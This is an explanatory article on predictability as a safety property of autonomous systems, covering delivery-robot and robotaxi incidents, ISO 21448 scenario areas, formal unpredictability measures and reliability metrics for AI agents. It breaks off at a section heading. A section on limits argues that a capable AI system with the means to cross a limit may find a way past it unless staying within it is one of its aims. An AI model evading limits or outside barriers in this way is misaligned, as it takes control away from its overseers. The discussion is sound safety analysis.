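# Predictability of behaviour as a safety property of autonomous systems

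## What counts as unexpected behaviour

Predictability is how well someone with given information can anticipate what a system will do or what will result. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and takes actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, some weapons and some aircraft software. Because no person checks every action, people who build, operate or walk past such a system rely on their own forecasts of what it will do. A surprise is behaviour that the forecaster did not anticipate. It may injure someone, make no difference or be useful.

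*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) gives a more exact account of autonomy, in which a system behaves autonomously if it performs five functions with little or no outside help. It perceives its surroundings, keeps an internal model of them up to date, selects the goals that matter at the moment, plans how to reach them, and adjusts its goals and planning as it learns. A factory delivery vehicle that finds its own way round a fallen crate performs most of these functions.

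Some autonomous systems are only software. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it answer questions and write computer code. An AI agent, in current usage, is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that it uses to carry out a task in many steps. Harel and his co-authors use "agent" more broadly, for any component that pursues goals.

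The safety vocabulary comes mostly from engineering standards. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard on electronic faults, defines harm as physical injury to people. UL 4600, a later standard for autonomous vehicles, uses the wider term "loss", which also covers property, animals and the environment (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). A hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a frequent bruise and a very rare death can carry comparable risk. Operating conditions are the places, inputs, users and circumstances in which the makers intend a system to work. For a delivery robot, they might be the pavements and crossings of certain districts, at walking pace, in anything short of heavy snow.

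### Three senses of "unexpected"

"Unexpected" can mean at least three things. Behaviour is *unforeseen* when the designers never considered it. It is *unanticipated* when an operator or bystander did not predict it, whatever the designers knew. It is *improbable* when the designers knew it could happen but judged it rare.

Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. The software tracked the front half of the bus and disregarded the rear half, which the car then hit. Presumably nobody on the design team had imagined this case, which makes the behaviour unforeseen. Behaviour can be unanticipated without such a gap in the design. ISO notes that the behaviour a developer intends may not match what the driver expects, as when a driver believes that a function is on when it is off. Pilots have the same problem with cockpit automation. Koopman and Widen's example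 of an improbable event is a sudden torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast. The designers may well have listed heavy rain among the conditions the car cannot handle, but the car must still cope when the rain arrives unexpectedly.

A crash in Tallinn shows how a single act can be unexpected in one of these senses but not in another. At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A city bus driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, said the robot had misread the signal, according to The Machine Record's case database entry *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company blamed a combination of the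 lighting after dark, a lit-up advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle lights lined up.

The bus driver did not anticipate that the robot would enter the crossing, or anticipated it too late. The transport company said that the driver had noticed the robot approaching, but a driver can notice a robot without predicting that it will drive out on red. The designers almost certainly foresaw this general kind of failure. Anyone who builds a machine to read traffic lights knows that it will sometimes misread one, and McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, had written about delivery robots' trouble with the rules of the road six weeks earlier. Starship seems to have missed the particular combination of darkness, bright advertising and awkwardly placed signals at that junction, since it routed its robots away from the place only after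 the crash. Each of these factors is familiar, but *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that an unknown dangerous scenario can come from an unknown combination of known factors as well as from an unknown factor.

An error that is improbable at any one crossing can be close to certain across a whole fleet over a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each robot misreads one signal in a million and the fleet makes ten million crossings a year. The operator should then expect about ten such errors a year.

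People may disagree even about what a system did. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that the robot left the scene before the police arrived. Starship replied that its telemetry showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road, where it stayed for several minutes. Moving a damaged machine out of traffic may be ordinary procedure to an operator but look like fleeing to a passenger on the bus. A claim that behaviour was unexpected is therefore incomplete unless one names the predictor, meaning whoever or whatever made the forecast, and the feature of the behaviour that was forecast.

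### Surprise and harm

An autonomous system's behaviour can be expected or unexpected, and either kind can be harmful or harmless. Most of it is expected and harmless, as when a delivery robot waits at the kerb for the light to change before crossing.

Unexpected behaviour can be harmless. On 31 August 2026, a woman running in Chicago filmed a crowd of delivery robots on the pavement. Their operator, Coco, said that a deployment error had caused several of them to reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The company apologised for the inconvenience, and the incident seems to have caused nothing worse.

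The Tallinn crash was unexpected and harmful, at least for the people on the bus. Koopman and Widen describe a worse case, in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian, and the car pulled over with the person underneath it. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen reject this excuse, and they seem right. The chain of collisions was improbable, but nobody needed to foresee it to set a rule that a car should locate a person it has just hit before moving off.

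Behaviour can be expected and still be harmful or hazardous. Developers programmed one driving automation system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and it did so until a recall over the safety defect. A designer could have predicted each of those rolling stops. Another system has been in a series of collisions with stopped and crossing vehicles, several of them fatal. The manufacturer says the driver should avoid such situations, but the crashes have continued. After enough of them, the pattern is no longer unexpected, though people still die in these crashes.

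Some cases fit more than one of the four categories, depending on whose expectations are used and how harm is defined. Robotaxis in San Francisco stopped in place when they met a situation they could not handle safely. Emergency responders in the city reported at least 55 incidents of interference with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. The designers intended these stops, but a fire crew on its way to a call could hardly have planned around them. No incident definitively led to an injury, so the stops were harmless under the narrow definition of harm, but Koopman and Widen count the added risk from delayed crews as a safety problem.

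### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Road-vehicle engineers have a similar fourfold division. The older standard, ISO 26262, assumes that a vehicle's intended function is safe, and deals with faults that make the vehicle depart from it. This assumption does not hold for vehicles that sense their surroundings. In one of ISO's examples, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The error comes from the limits of what the system can perceive, not from a failed part. ISO 21448, whose first edition appeared in June 2022, addresses hazards of this sort. Its introduction lists "unexpected behaviour due to decision making algorithm and/or divergent human expectations" among their causes. A revision has been at the working-draft stage since July 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute.

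The standard sorts scenarios (sequences of events in traffic) by whether the engineers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The table adds invented examples for a delivery robot.

| Area | Scenario | Example | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A clear green light in daylight | Check that it stays safe |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Low sun behind a signal, which caused misreadings in trials | Change the function until the risk is acceptable |
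| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A junction where lighting and signals combine to mislead the robot | Search for it, and test until the remaining risk is demonstrably low |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A street market that nobody planned for and the robot passes safely | Nothing urgent; testing may bring it to light |

Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3, but the unknown hazardous scenarios of area 3 are harder to reduce. This takes two steps, which *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes for simulated navigation tests. First, software generates layouts with clutter, narrow passages or blocked views, and a simulator runs the navigation software through them. If the navigation software violates a safety boundary in some layout, the engineers have found an area 3 scenario, which moves to area 2 because it is now known. Second, they devise a remedy and show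 that the risk is acceptable, which moves the scenario to area 1. After the first step, the failure is no longer unexpected, but the vehicle is no safer and will still fail in that layout until someone changes it.

The size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. A hundred scenarios that could each scratch a bumper take up more room than one that could kill someone. The final safety argument must therefore also account for probability and severity, using explicit evaluation for the known scenarios and statistical testing for the unknown ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review whose title abbreviates the standard's term "safety of the intended functionality", finds that the standard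 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how large the set of hazardous scenarios is. Engineers therefore have to reduce this set without being able to measure its size directly.

"Known" in this scheme means known to the engineers, so the areas separate scenarios they foresaw from those they did not. The risk estimate accounts for improbable scenarios. The scheme has no separate area for what a driver or pedestrian fails to anticipate, although ISO insists that users need to properly understand a function's behaviour and limits.

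### Why no list of situations is complete

Automotive safety engineers have usually listed hazards, analysed the risk of each and reduced it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. This method covers only the hazards on the list. Omissions mattered less in a conventional car, because a human driver dealt with them. A driverless car must handle them alone, so some safety engineers began to treat surprise as a problem in itself.

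Harel and colleagues argue that designers cannot close the gap by working harder at the list. They take a modest machine, a robot that parks cars, and ask whether it will discover a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under a parked vehicle, and what it will do if someone runs after it shouting. Customers may fairly ask such questions, and there is no end to them. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, give five reasons why no engineer can predict everything a system will encounter:

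- People will invent new objects and systems after the machine is in use, and its owners may not install updates.
- Developers sometimes leave out unlikely events to save time and money.
- A successful product will reach places that its developers never studied.
- The possible combinations of actions and conditions grow exponentially, beyond what any testing tool can analyse.
- Attackers look for weaknesses, which are by definition the things that the developers did not prepare for.

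Leaving out unlikely events is a choice, and a richer or more cautious company could include more of them. Combinations of conditions are harder to cover, because thirty conditions that can each be present or absent already yield more than a billion cases. Attackers look for the cases a company has missed, so the rarity of those cases in ordinary use gives little protection.

Although the argument shows that unforeseen situations will occur, they need not lead to unforeseen behaviour. A robot that meets an object that is on no list may still behave as its designers would have predicted, for example by stopping. Marron and colleagues build on this possibility by proposing general rules that need no catalogue of situations, such as that a system should slow down when it cannot understand what is happening. This would mean reducing speed on a highway and could mean halting immediately on a factory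 floor.

Rules for unfamiliar situations help only if the system recognises that it is in one. Koopman and Widen doubt that machine-learning systems can do this reliably. If few people in the training data wear yellow, a car's software may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker directing traffic, or even as a person, and so will not apply the rules. The cautious response can also be a nuisance, as it was when robotaxis stood still in San Francisco.

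Koopman and Widen also question the premise of ISO 21448 that engineers can find and fix enough scenarios before release to remove unreasonable risk. This may not hold if there are many hazards and each is very rare. If there are ten thousand hazards and each turns up once in a hundred million miles, together they turn up once in ten thousand miles, and a team that fixes a hundred of them has removed one per cent of the problem. ISO 21448 does provide for monitoring and improvement after release, but by then the public is already exposed to the remaining hazards.

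Designers cannot prevent every surprise from an autonomous system, which raises three questions. What does it mean to call a system predictable when the designer, the operator and the passer-by each know different things about it? Does a long run with few surprises show that the system is safe? When is surprise acceptable, or even the reason for using such a system?

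## How predictability is defined

Calling a system "predictable" has a definite meaning only when it is clear who is predicting, what they are predicting, from what information, how far ahead, and in which conditions. For example, a pedestrian who sees a delivery robot roll towards the kerb wants to know whether it will stop in the next two seconds, while the fleet's manager wants to know how many robots will get stuck next month. One of these predictions may be easy and the other practically impossible.

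| | Pedestrian | Fleet manager |
|---|---|---|
| Who predicts | A passer-by who has never met such a robot | An analyst with a statistical model |
| What | One action: stopping or not | An outcome: the number of stuck robots |
| Information | The robot's speed and the colour of the light | A year of logs and next month's routes |
| How far ahead | Two seconds | A month |
| Conditions | This crossing, at dusk | Every district the fleet serves, in winter |

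### The five parameters

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes predictions made by a person, by the system itself and by a separate program. Many machine-learning systems attach a confidence to each answer, which is in effect a prediction of their own success. A separate program can use information that the system lacks, such as how other systems have performed. If stronger systems have failed at a task, this one may fail too. People carry over expectations from other settings. Drivers, for example, predict what other cars will do from long experience of human driving, so a self-driving car that behaves even slightly differently may surprise them. This warning comes from a 2020 technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued as *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

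People may want to predict a system's individual actions, their outcomes, or whether it will stay within a limit, such as a top speed or a line a robot must not cross. An action can be easy to predict even when its outcome is not. If a spam filter lets every message through, anyone can predict what it will do with the next email. But predicting whether this will be a mistake requires knowing whether the email is spam, which is what the filter was supposed to determine. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about any program that gives everything the same label, and conclude that a simpler system has more predictable behaviour but not necessarily more predictable success.

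A loose prediction is usually easier to get right than an exact one. Real-Time's *Predictability*, a reference page on software that must act by a deadline, describes how engineers use this. They allow an action more time than it normally needs, enough to cover the usual delays, so it happens later but its timing is more certain.

Zhou and colleagues call a forecast anticipative if it is made before the system runs, and reactive if it is made after the system has produced an output but before the output takes effect, as when a content filter checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Judging a finished answer is easier than predicting an unwritten one. But a reactive forecast is possible only if something can hold the output back, which is impossible once a car has swerved.

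The prediction horizon matters even for machines that follow fixed laws. The research group AI Impacts argues that nobody can predict the path of a pinball bouncing between disks for more than 12 bounces, because nobody can measure its position more finely than the width of an atom. It is easy to predict the next bounce, or that the ball will eventually roll out at the bottom. Conditions also matter, because someone who can predict a robot's behaviour perfectly on a dry afternoon may be unable to do so when it snows.

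The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines predictability as a property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The committee behind the standard reproduces this wording in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*. The committee adapted the definition from an older one that concerned assumptions about personal data.

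The standard's definition loosely identifies who predicts (stakeholders) and what they predict (outputs). Stakeholders could be engineers or passing cyclists. The standard's examples of outputs are content, forecasts, recommendations and decisions, which cover a car's decision to brake but may not cover whether anyone gets hurt. The definition doesn't specify what information stakeholders have, how far ahead they predict, or under what conditions. The 2020 report more specifically defines predictability as people's capacity to infer a system's next actions in a given environment, but it doesn't specify what those people know.

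Neither definition includes a scale for measuring predictability. According to Real-Time's page, "predictable" by itself means only "not unpredictable", and an engineer also needs to know how predictable something is and by what measure.

### Unpredictability as the lowest reachable loss

Zhou and colleagues supply a measure. They define unpredictability as the lowest average forecasting loss that any predictor can reach within a given budget. For separate tasks that do not affect one another, the definition is:

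Q(p, ℰ, F_b) = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| i, s, u | A task (or "instance"), a system and a user | A journey, the car's software, a passenger |
| ℰ | How often each combination of task, system and user occurs | The mix of journeys the car makes |
| V and v | Validity, a measure of how good or safe the result is, and the value it turns out to have | 1 for safe arrival, 0 for anything else |
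| p | The true probability of each value of V | The real chance of arriving safely |
| p̂ | A predictor's estimate of p | A forecast of 90% |
| F_b | A family of predictors, with a budget b that limits data, computing power or the number of inputs | All formulas of one kind that use one fact about the road |
| S | The loss, a penalty for the gap between forecast and result | The square of the gap |
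| E | The average over all tasks and results | The average over all journeys |
| Q | Unpredictability | The loss of the best formula |

The formula gives the lowest average loss among all predictors that the budget allows. The full definition adds the history of everything the systems and users have done so far, and a horizon h between the forecast and the result. With these additions, the formula includes all five parameters. F_b represents who predicts, V what they predict, the description of i, s, u and the history their information, h the horizon, and ℰ the conditions.

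The loss S should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. Zhou and colleagues use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. If someone forecasts a 90% chance of safe arrival, the loss is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the car arrives safely and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.

Six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, illustrate the definition. They drive on roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5%, but they fail in different conditions. Car A's performance depends on the bends, car B's on the fog, and C's and D's on both. E and F show no simple pattern.

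Suppose the budget allows only one measurement and only logistic functions, which convert a measurement into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Such a function can forecast A from the bends or B from the fog, so Q is low for both cars. C and D have a higher Q until the budget allows both measurements at once. E and F stay hard to predict even with both measurements, and a more complicated function may or may not find a pattern in their behaviour.

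An owner who knows only the average cannot tell these cars apart. If each journey either succeeds or fails, a forecast of 62.5% for every journey gives every car a Brier loss of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. The owner of A can forecast far better by looking at a map, and can leave the car at home when the route goes over a mountain, an option the owner of E does not have. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the more predictable car is preferable, all else being equal. That qualification is needed because a car that crashed on every journey would have a Q of zero.

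### Chance and ignorance

If a result is partly a matter of chance, some loss remains whatever the budget. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best forecast is a 70% chance of heads, which has a loss of 0.09 when the coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails. The lowest possible average loss is therefore 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A forecaster who does not know the coin does worse. For any forecast q, the average loss is

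0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The 0.21 comes from chance, so learning the coin's bias doesn't change it. The term (q − 0.7)² comes from ignorance and disappears once the forecaster knows the bias. Someone who thinks the coin is fair and forecasts 50% has a loss of 0.25, of which 0.04 comes from ignorance. Statisticians call the chance part aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty and the ignorance part epistemic uncertainty. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) illustrates the same distinction with a die, since a person can know everything about how a die works and still not know what it will roll.

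An operator who cannot predict a system's behaviour should first observe it for longer, because more observations reduce ignorance. If the remaining unpredictability is due to chance, further observation will not help, and the operator has to change the system or limit the harm from its bad results.

An operator cannot always tell which of the two they face, because what counts as chance depends on the information used to predict it. A predictor using a fast camera pointed at the thumb that flips the coin might well beat 0.21. Similarly, the failures of cars E and F could look random if the predictor uses only data on bends and fog, but turn out to vary with the angle of the sun once someone measures it.

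### The validity envelope

A car need not take every journey, so it is useful to know where it is reliable. Zhou and colleagues define its validity envelope as the largest part of ℰ in which expected validity is at least ω and the predictor's average loss is at most σ. For example, ω might be 95% and σ 0.05. These thresholds exclude conditions in which the car performs badly or its performance is hard to predict. Car A's envelope covers the straighter roads, while Car E's might be almost empty even though the two cars have the same average performance.

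A system's makers choose its operating conditions, which can differ from its envelope. If the makers of car A sell it for use on mountain passes, its operating conditions extend well beyond its envelope.

Taken literally, the definition is too loose, because both of its requirements apply to averages. Suppose car A arrives safely on the straightest 62.5% of journeys and fails on the rest, and the predictor knows this. With ω at 95%, the largest qualifying set contains all the safe journeys plus about 3.3% of all journeys on which the car is certain to fail, since 62.5 out of 65.8 is still 95%. The limit on loss does not exclude these failures, because the predictor forecasts them perfectly. Zhou and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which accepts a journey only if its own forecast reaches a threshold. This rule is better where a failure can injure someone. It is also easy to apply,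 since the car can decline any journey that falls below the threshold, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the forecasts.

### Determinism, consistency, reliability and explainability

A system is *deterministic* if the same starting state and the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour. According to Real-Time's page, engineers often mistakenly treat "deterministic" and "predictable" as synonyms. The page places determinism at the far end of a scale of predictability. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, Q reaches this end point, zero, if results involve no chance and F_b contains every computable function, but real predictors have much smaller budgets.

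A deterministic system can still be hard to predict. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) recounts how the mathematician Stephen Wolfram argued that some programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. For example, a patrol robot might choose its turns with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change colour by a fixed rule. At each corner, it runs the automaton for a billion steps and turns left or right according to the colour of one cell. If the automaton is irreducible, a guard with an equally fast computer cannot learn the next turn before the robot makes it. Large-scale behaviour may be easier to predict. The paper also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one ignores the small details.

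*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) notes that "frozen" systems, which do not learn after release, can still be unpredictable. In some of them, the output depends on an internal state as well as the input, so someone who cannot see that state may find that the same input leads to different outputs.

*Consistency* is how far a system does the same thing each time it is given the same task. A floor cleaner that sets off in a random direction whenever it bumps into something has very little consistency. Its owner can't predict its moves, but can still predict its outcome and whether it will stay within a limit. If the door is shut, the owner can be fairly confident that most of the floor will be clean in an hour, and certain that the machine will still be in the room. Similarly, one person whom Schuff and colleagues asked about AI systems would not trust a system that behaved randomly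 unless it was "controlled random", like a program that picks at random from a fixed set of pictures.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines *reliability* as "consistent intended behaviour and results". A delivery robot that fails on one trip in ten thousand is reliable. If its failures follow no pattern, the best forecast for every trip is a 99.99% chance of success, and the Brier loss is about 0.0001. By Zhou and colleagues' measure, the robot is almost perfectly predictable, and for someone planning parcel deliveries it is, but every failure still comes as a surprise. The average loss is small because failures are rare, regardless of the damage they do, so anyone concerned about a rare, serious failure has to check separately how well the predictor forecasts it. An unreliable system can also be easy to predict, such as a robot that breaks down whenever it rains. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature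 Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) likewise separates reliability from predictability because a failure may itself be predictable.

The same vocabulary defines *explainability* as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. An explanation often comes too late to be a forecast. Starship could explain why its robot misread the signal in Tallinn, but only after the crash. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. They care less about whether someone can explain the failure than about whether someone could have anticipated it. An explanation does help if it improves later forecasts, and Starship did reroute its robots away from that junction.

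Schuff and colleagues tested whether explanations improve people's forecasts. They gave 200 people a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for the words. It makes regular mistakes, particularly with negations, such as labelling "Wasn't good" as positive. Each participant saw 20 reviews with the program's labels. Some participants also saw a heat map or a bar chart of how much each word had counted, and some could type in sentences of their own. Then they all predicted how the program would label new sentences.

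The explanations were accurate, because the program does work by adding up word scores. They changed how predictable the program felt, but not how often people predicted it correctly. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people predicted the program less well, but it felt no less predictable to them. Each group had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. It does suggest that users' impressions are an unreliable measure of how well they can anticipate a system.

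People can also predict a system's behaviour without being able to explain it. Most passengers know what a lift will do when they press a button, but don't know how it decides which floor to visit first. According to the 2020 ISO/IEC report, trust in technology often rests on this sort of knowledge.

### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

The floor cleaner's owner can predict the outcome because the room has walls, but other outcomes are predictable because the system is good at reaching them. *Belief in Intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". To guess either player's next move, Yudkowsky can only look for the best move he can find himself, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the stronger player helps him predict who will win, but not which moves either player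 will make.

Predicting that Kasparov will win requires knowing that he is trying to win, whereas the slope of a pinball table is enough to predict that the ball will end up at the bottom. If Kasparov were trying to lose, a well-informed forecaster would predict a loss without knowing any more about the moves.

Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. If someone could, that person could make the same decisions as the system and would therefore be as smart as it is. This contradicts the definition of the system as smarter than any human.

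The proof shows only that an unaided person cannot predict all of the system's decisions. A person may still guess many single decisions correctly, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. The proof also does not cover people who use computers to predict, because someone who runs a copy of a chess program on a second computer can foresee every move without becoming a better player. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, Yampolskiy has argued that Q cannot be zero when V is the exact action and the budget is one human mind.

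A designer can often accept not knowing exactly what a system will do. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which move it would play on each turn, but could predict that it would try to win. He also cites what others have named Vinge's Principle: anyone who designs an agent more intelligent than they are has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

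### Whether a capable system will respect a limit

The forecasts that matter for safety are often about compliance, for example that a robot will stay off the road or that an AI agent will not delete files outside its folder. Yampolskiy's proof does not carry over to these forecasts, because they rule out some actions without specifying which of the others the system will choose. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. The novice can predict this without being able to choose the program's moves, so there is no contradiction.

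The proof therefore does not rule out such forecasts, but it gives no reason to believe any particular one. The novice is right about the chess program because the program has no arm. A forecaster can expect a system to stay within a limit because the system lacks the means to cross it, because something outside the system would stop it, or because the system does not aim to cross it. Each of these reasons can fail as systems become more capable.

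A prediction that a system will not do something is most secure when the system really lacks the means to do it. One of Yampolskiy's sources gives the example of alchemy, where people know chemistry well enough to rule out making gold from lead with ordinary chemicals, however intelligent the agent that tries. But the forecaster has to know all the means that the system has. This is difficult for systems that the article on uncontainability, as Yampolskiy quotes it, calls *strongly* uncontainable, which know facts that people do not and can use them in strategies that nobody would have recognised as workable. A novice can easily list everything a chess program is connected to, but nobody can do this for a program that has a web browser and can write and run its own code.

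An outside barrier, such as a governor on a motor or a program that checks each command before it takes effect, does not require anyone to predict the commands. But it needs a limit it can check, such as "no faster than six kilometres an hour". It cannot check "do no harm", because whether a command does harm depends on what the people nearby do next.

If the system has the means to cross a limit and nothing would stop it, the forecast depends on its aims. The reasoning used to predict that Kasparov would win also implies that a system very good at reaching its goal will find a way past a limit that is in its way, unless staying within the limit is one of its aims. Everyone knew Kasparov was trying to win, but the designers of a trained AI system have to infer its aims from how they trained it and how it has behaved so far.

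Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide for every program whether it will ever show a given kind of behaviour. But engineers rarely need a method that works for every program. They can often prove that a particular program stays within a limit, especially if its programmers wrote it with such a proof in mind.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, although people can still make AI safer. His proof does not establish this, because someone who cannot predict any of a system's moves may still know that all of them will stay within a limit. The conclusion may still be true for another reason, since a proof about a robot's software holds in practice only if the brakes work, the sensors detect what is there and the proof's assumptions about the street are correct.

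## How predictability and surprise are measured

Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the loss, or prediction error, of the best predictor that a given budget allows. Nobody can try every predictor, and testing one shows only that unpredictability is no higher than that predictor's loss. Researchers therefore measure narrower things, such as how often a system's result changes when it repeats a task, or how well one predictor forecasts the system's successes. They can also calculate how improbable a single odd event was under some model of normal behaviour.

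*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for AI agents, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It uses "predictability" narrowly to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so the predictor is always the agent itself.

### Consistency across identical runs

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. The researchers run each task several times and call the share of successful runs p. The score is

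C = mean over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose agent A always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20, while agent B solves each task 80% of the time. A scores 1 and B scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but only A's owner can learn which tasks to give to someone else, because B could fail any of them.

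B has an advantage if someone can check its work. In five attempts at a task, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. Researchers call the first probability pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works cares about pass@k, while an airline whose agent handles refunds cares about pass^k.

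When each task is run only a few times, an inconsistent agent's score tends to be too high. With five runs per task, B will by luck succeed every time on about a third of the tasks, and each of those tasks scores 1. B's score will average 0.49 instead of 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues intend the score to describe the runs they observed, but a buyer wants to know how the agent will behave on the next run.

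An earlier formula erred in the other direction by giving zero to every task whose runs did not all agree, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results website. For a task with four successes in five runs, it divided the variance corrected for small samples (0.20) by the uncorrected variance (0.16), subtracted the result (1.25) from 1, and replaced the negative answer with zero. The new formula gives 0.36 for the same task, so consistency figures from the preprint are not comparable with the current ones.

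Agents can also reach the same result by different routes. For example, an agent might search, read and then write on one run, and read, search and then write on another. Both runs use the same actions equally often, so the agent's score for the mix of actions is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in three steps, so its score for order is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The order matters to an engineer who has to undo what the agent did. Another measure covers resources such as money and time. It divides the standard deviation of each resource's use by its mean, averages the results and converts the average x into a score, e^(−x). For money alone, if a task costs a dollar on average with a standard deviation of 50 cents, the score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

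Identical runs of a language model can differ even when randomness is turned off. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable one. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most probable word. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever they could, yet their results still varied. Part of the cause is that computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. Users can't see the server's load, so the variation looks random to them.

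Some of the variation comes from other sources. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do not let users set the temperature, so their runs may include deliberate randomness. Web pages can also change between runs.

### An agent's confidence in its own work

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. Because the agent gives this rating only after acting, the rating comes too late to stop a mistaken refund that has already reached the customer.

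*Calibration* compares a system's stated confidence with its success rate. The researchers group tasks by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. They subtract the result from 1 so that a higher score is better. For example, if a coding agent states 90% confidence on a group of bug reports but is right on only 55% of them, the gap for that group is 0.35.

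*Discrimination* measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success received the higher confidence, with ties usually counting as half. An agent that solves seven tasks and fails three has 21 such pairs. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score from the previous section penalises both kinds of error. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the average loss from 1 and use the result as their overall predictability score. The table shows three ways an agent that solves seven out of ten tasks might state its confidence.

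| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | 1 − Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% every time | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The agent that gives every task a 70% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which three tasks it will fail. The agent that gives each task either 95% or 30% is less well calibrated, since it never succeeds on the tasks it rates at 30%. But it is much more useful, because its owner can accept the results rated at 95% and check the others.

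The Brier-based score also depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds on a fraction a of its tasks and always states a as its confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.76 at 60% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%. The score rises even though the agent is no better at telling its successes from its failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy, but this is not quite true of the Brier-based score.

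### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

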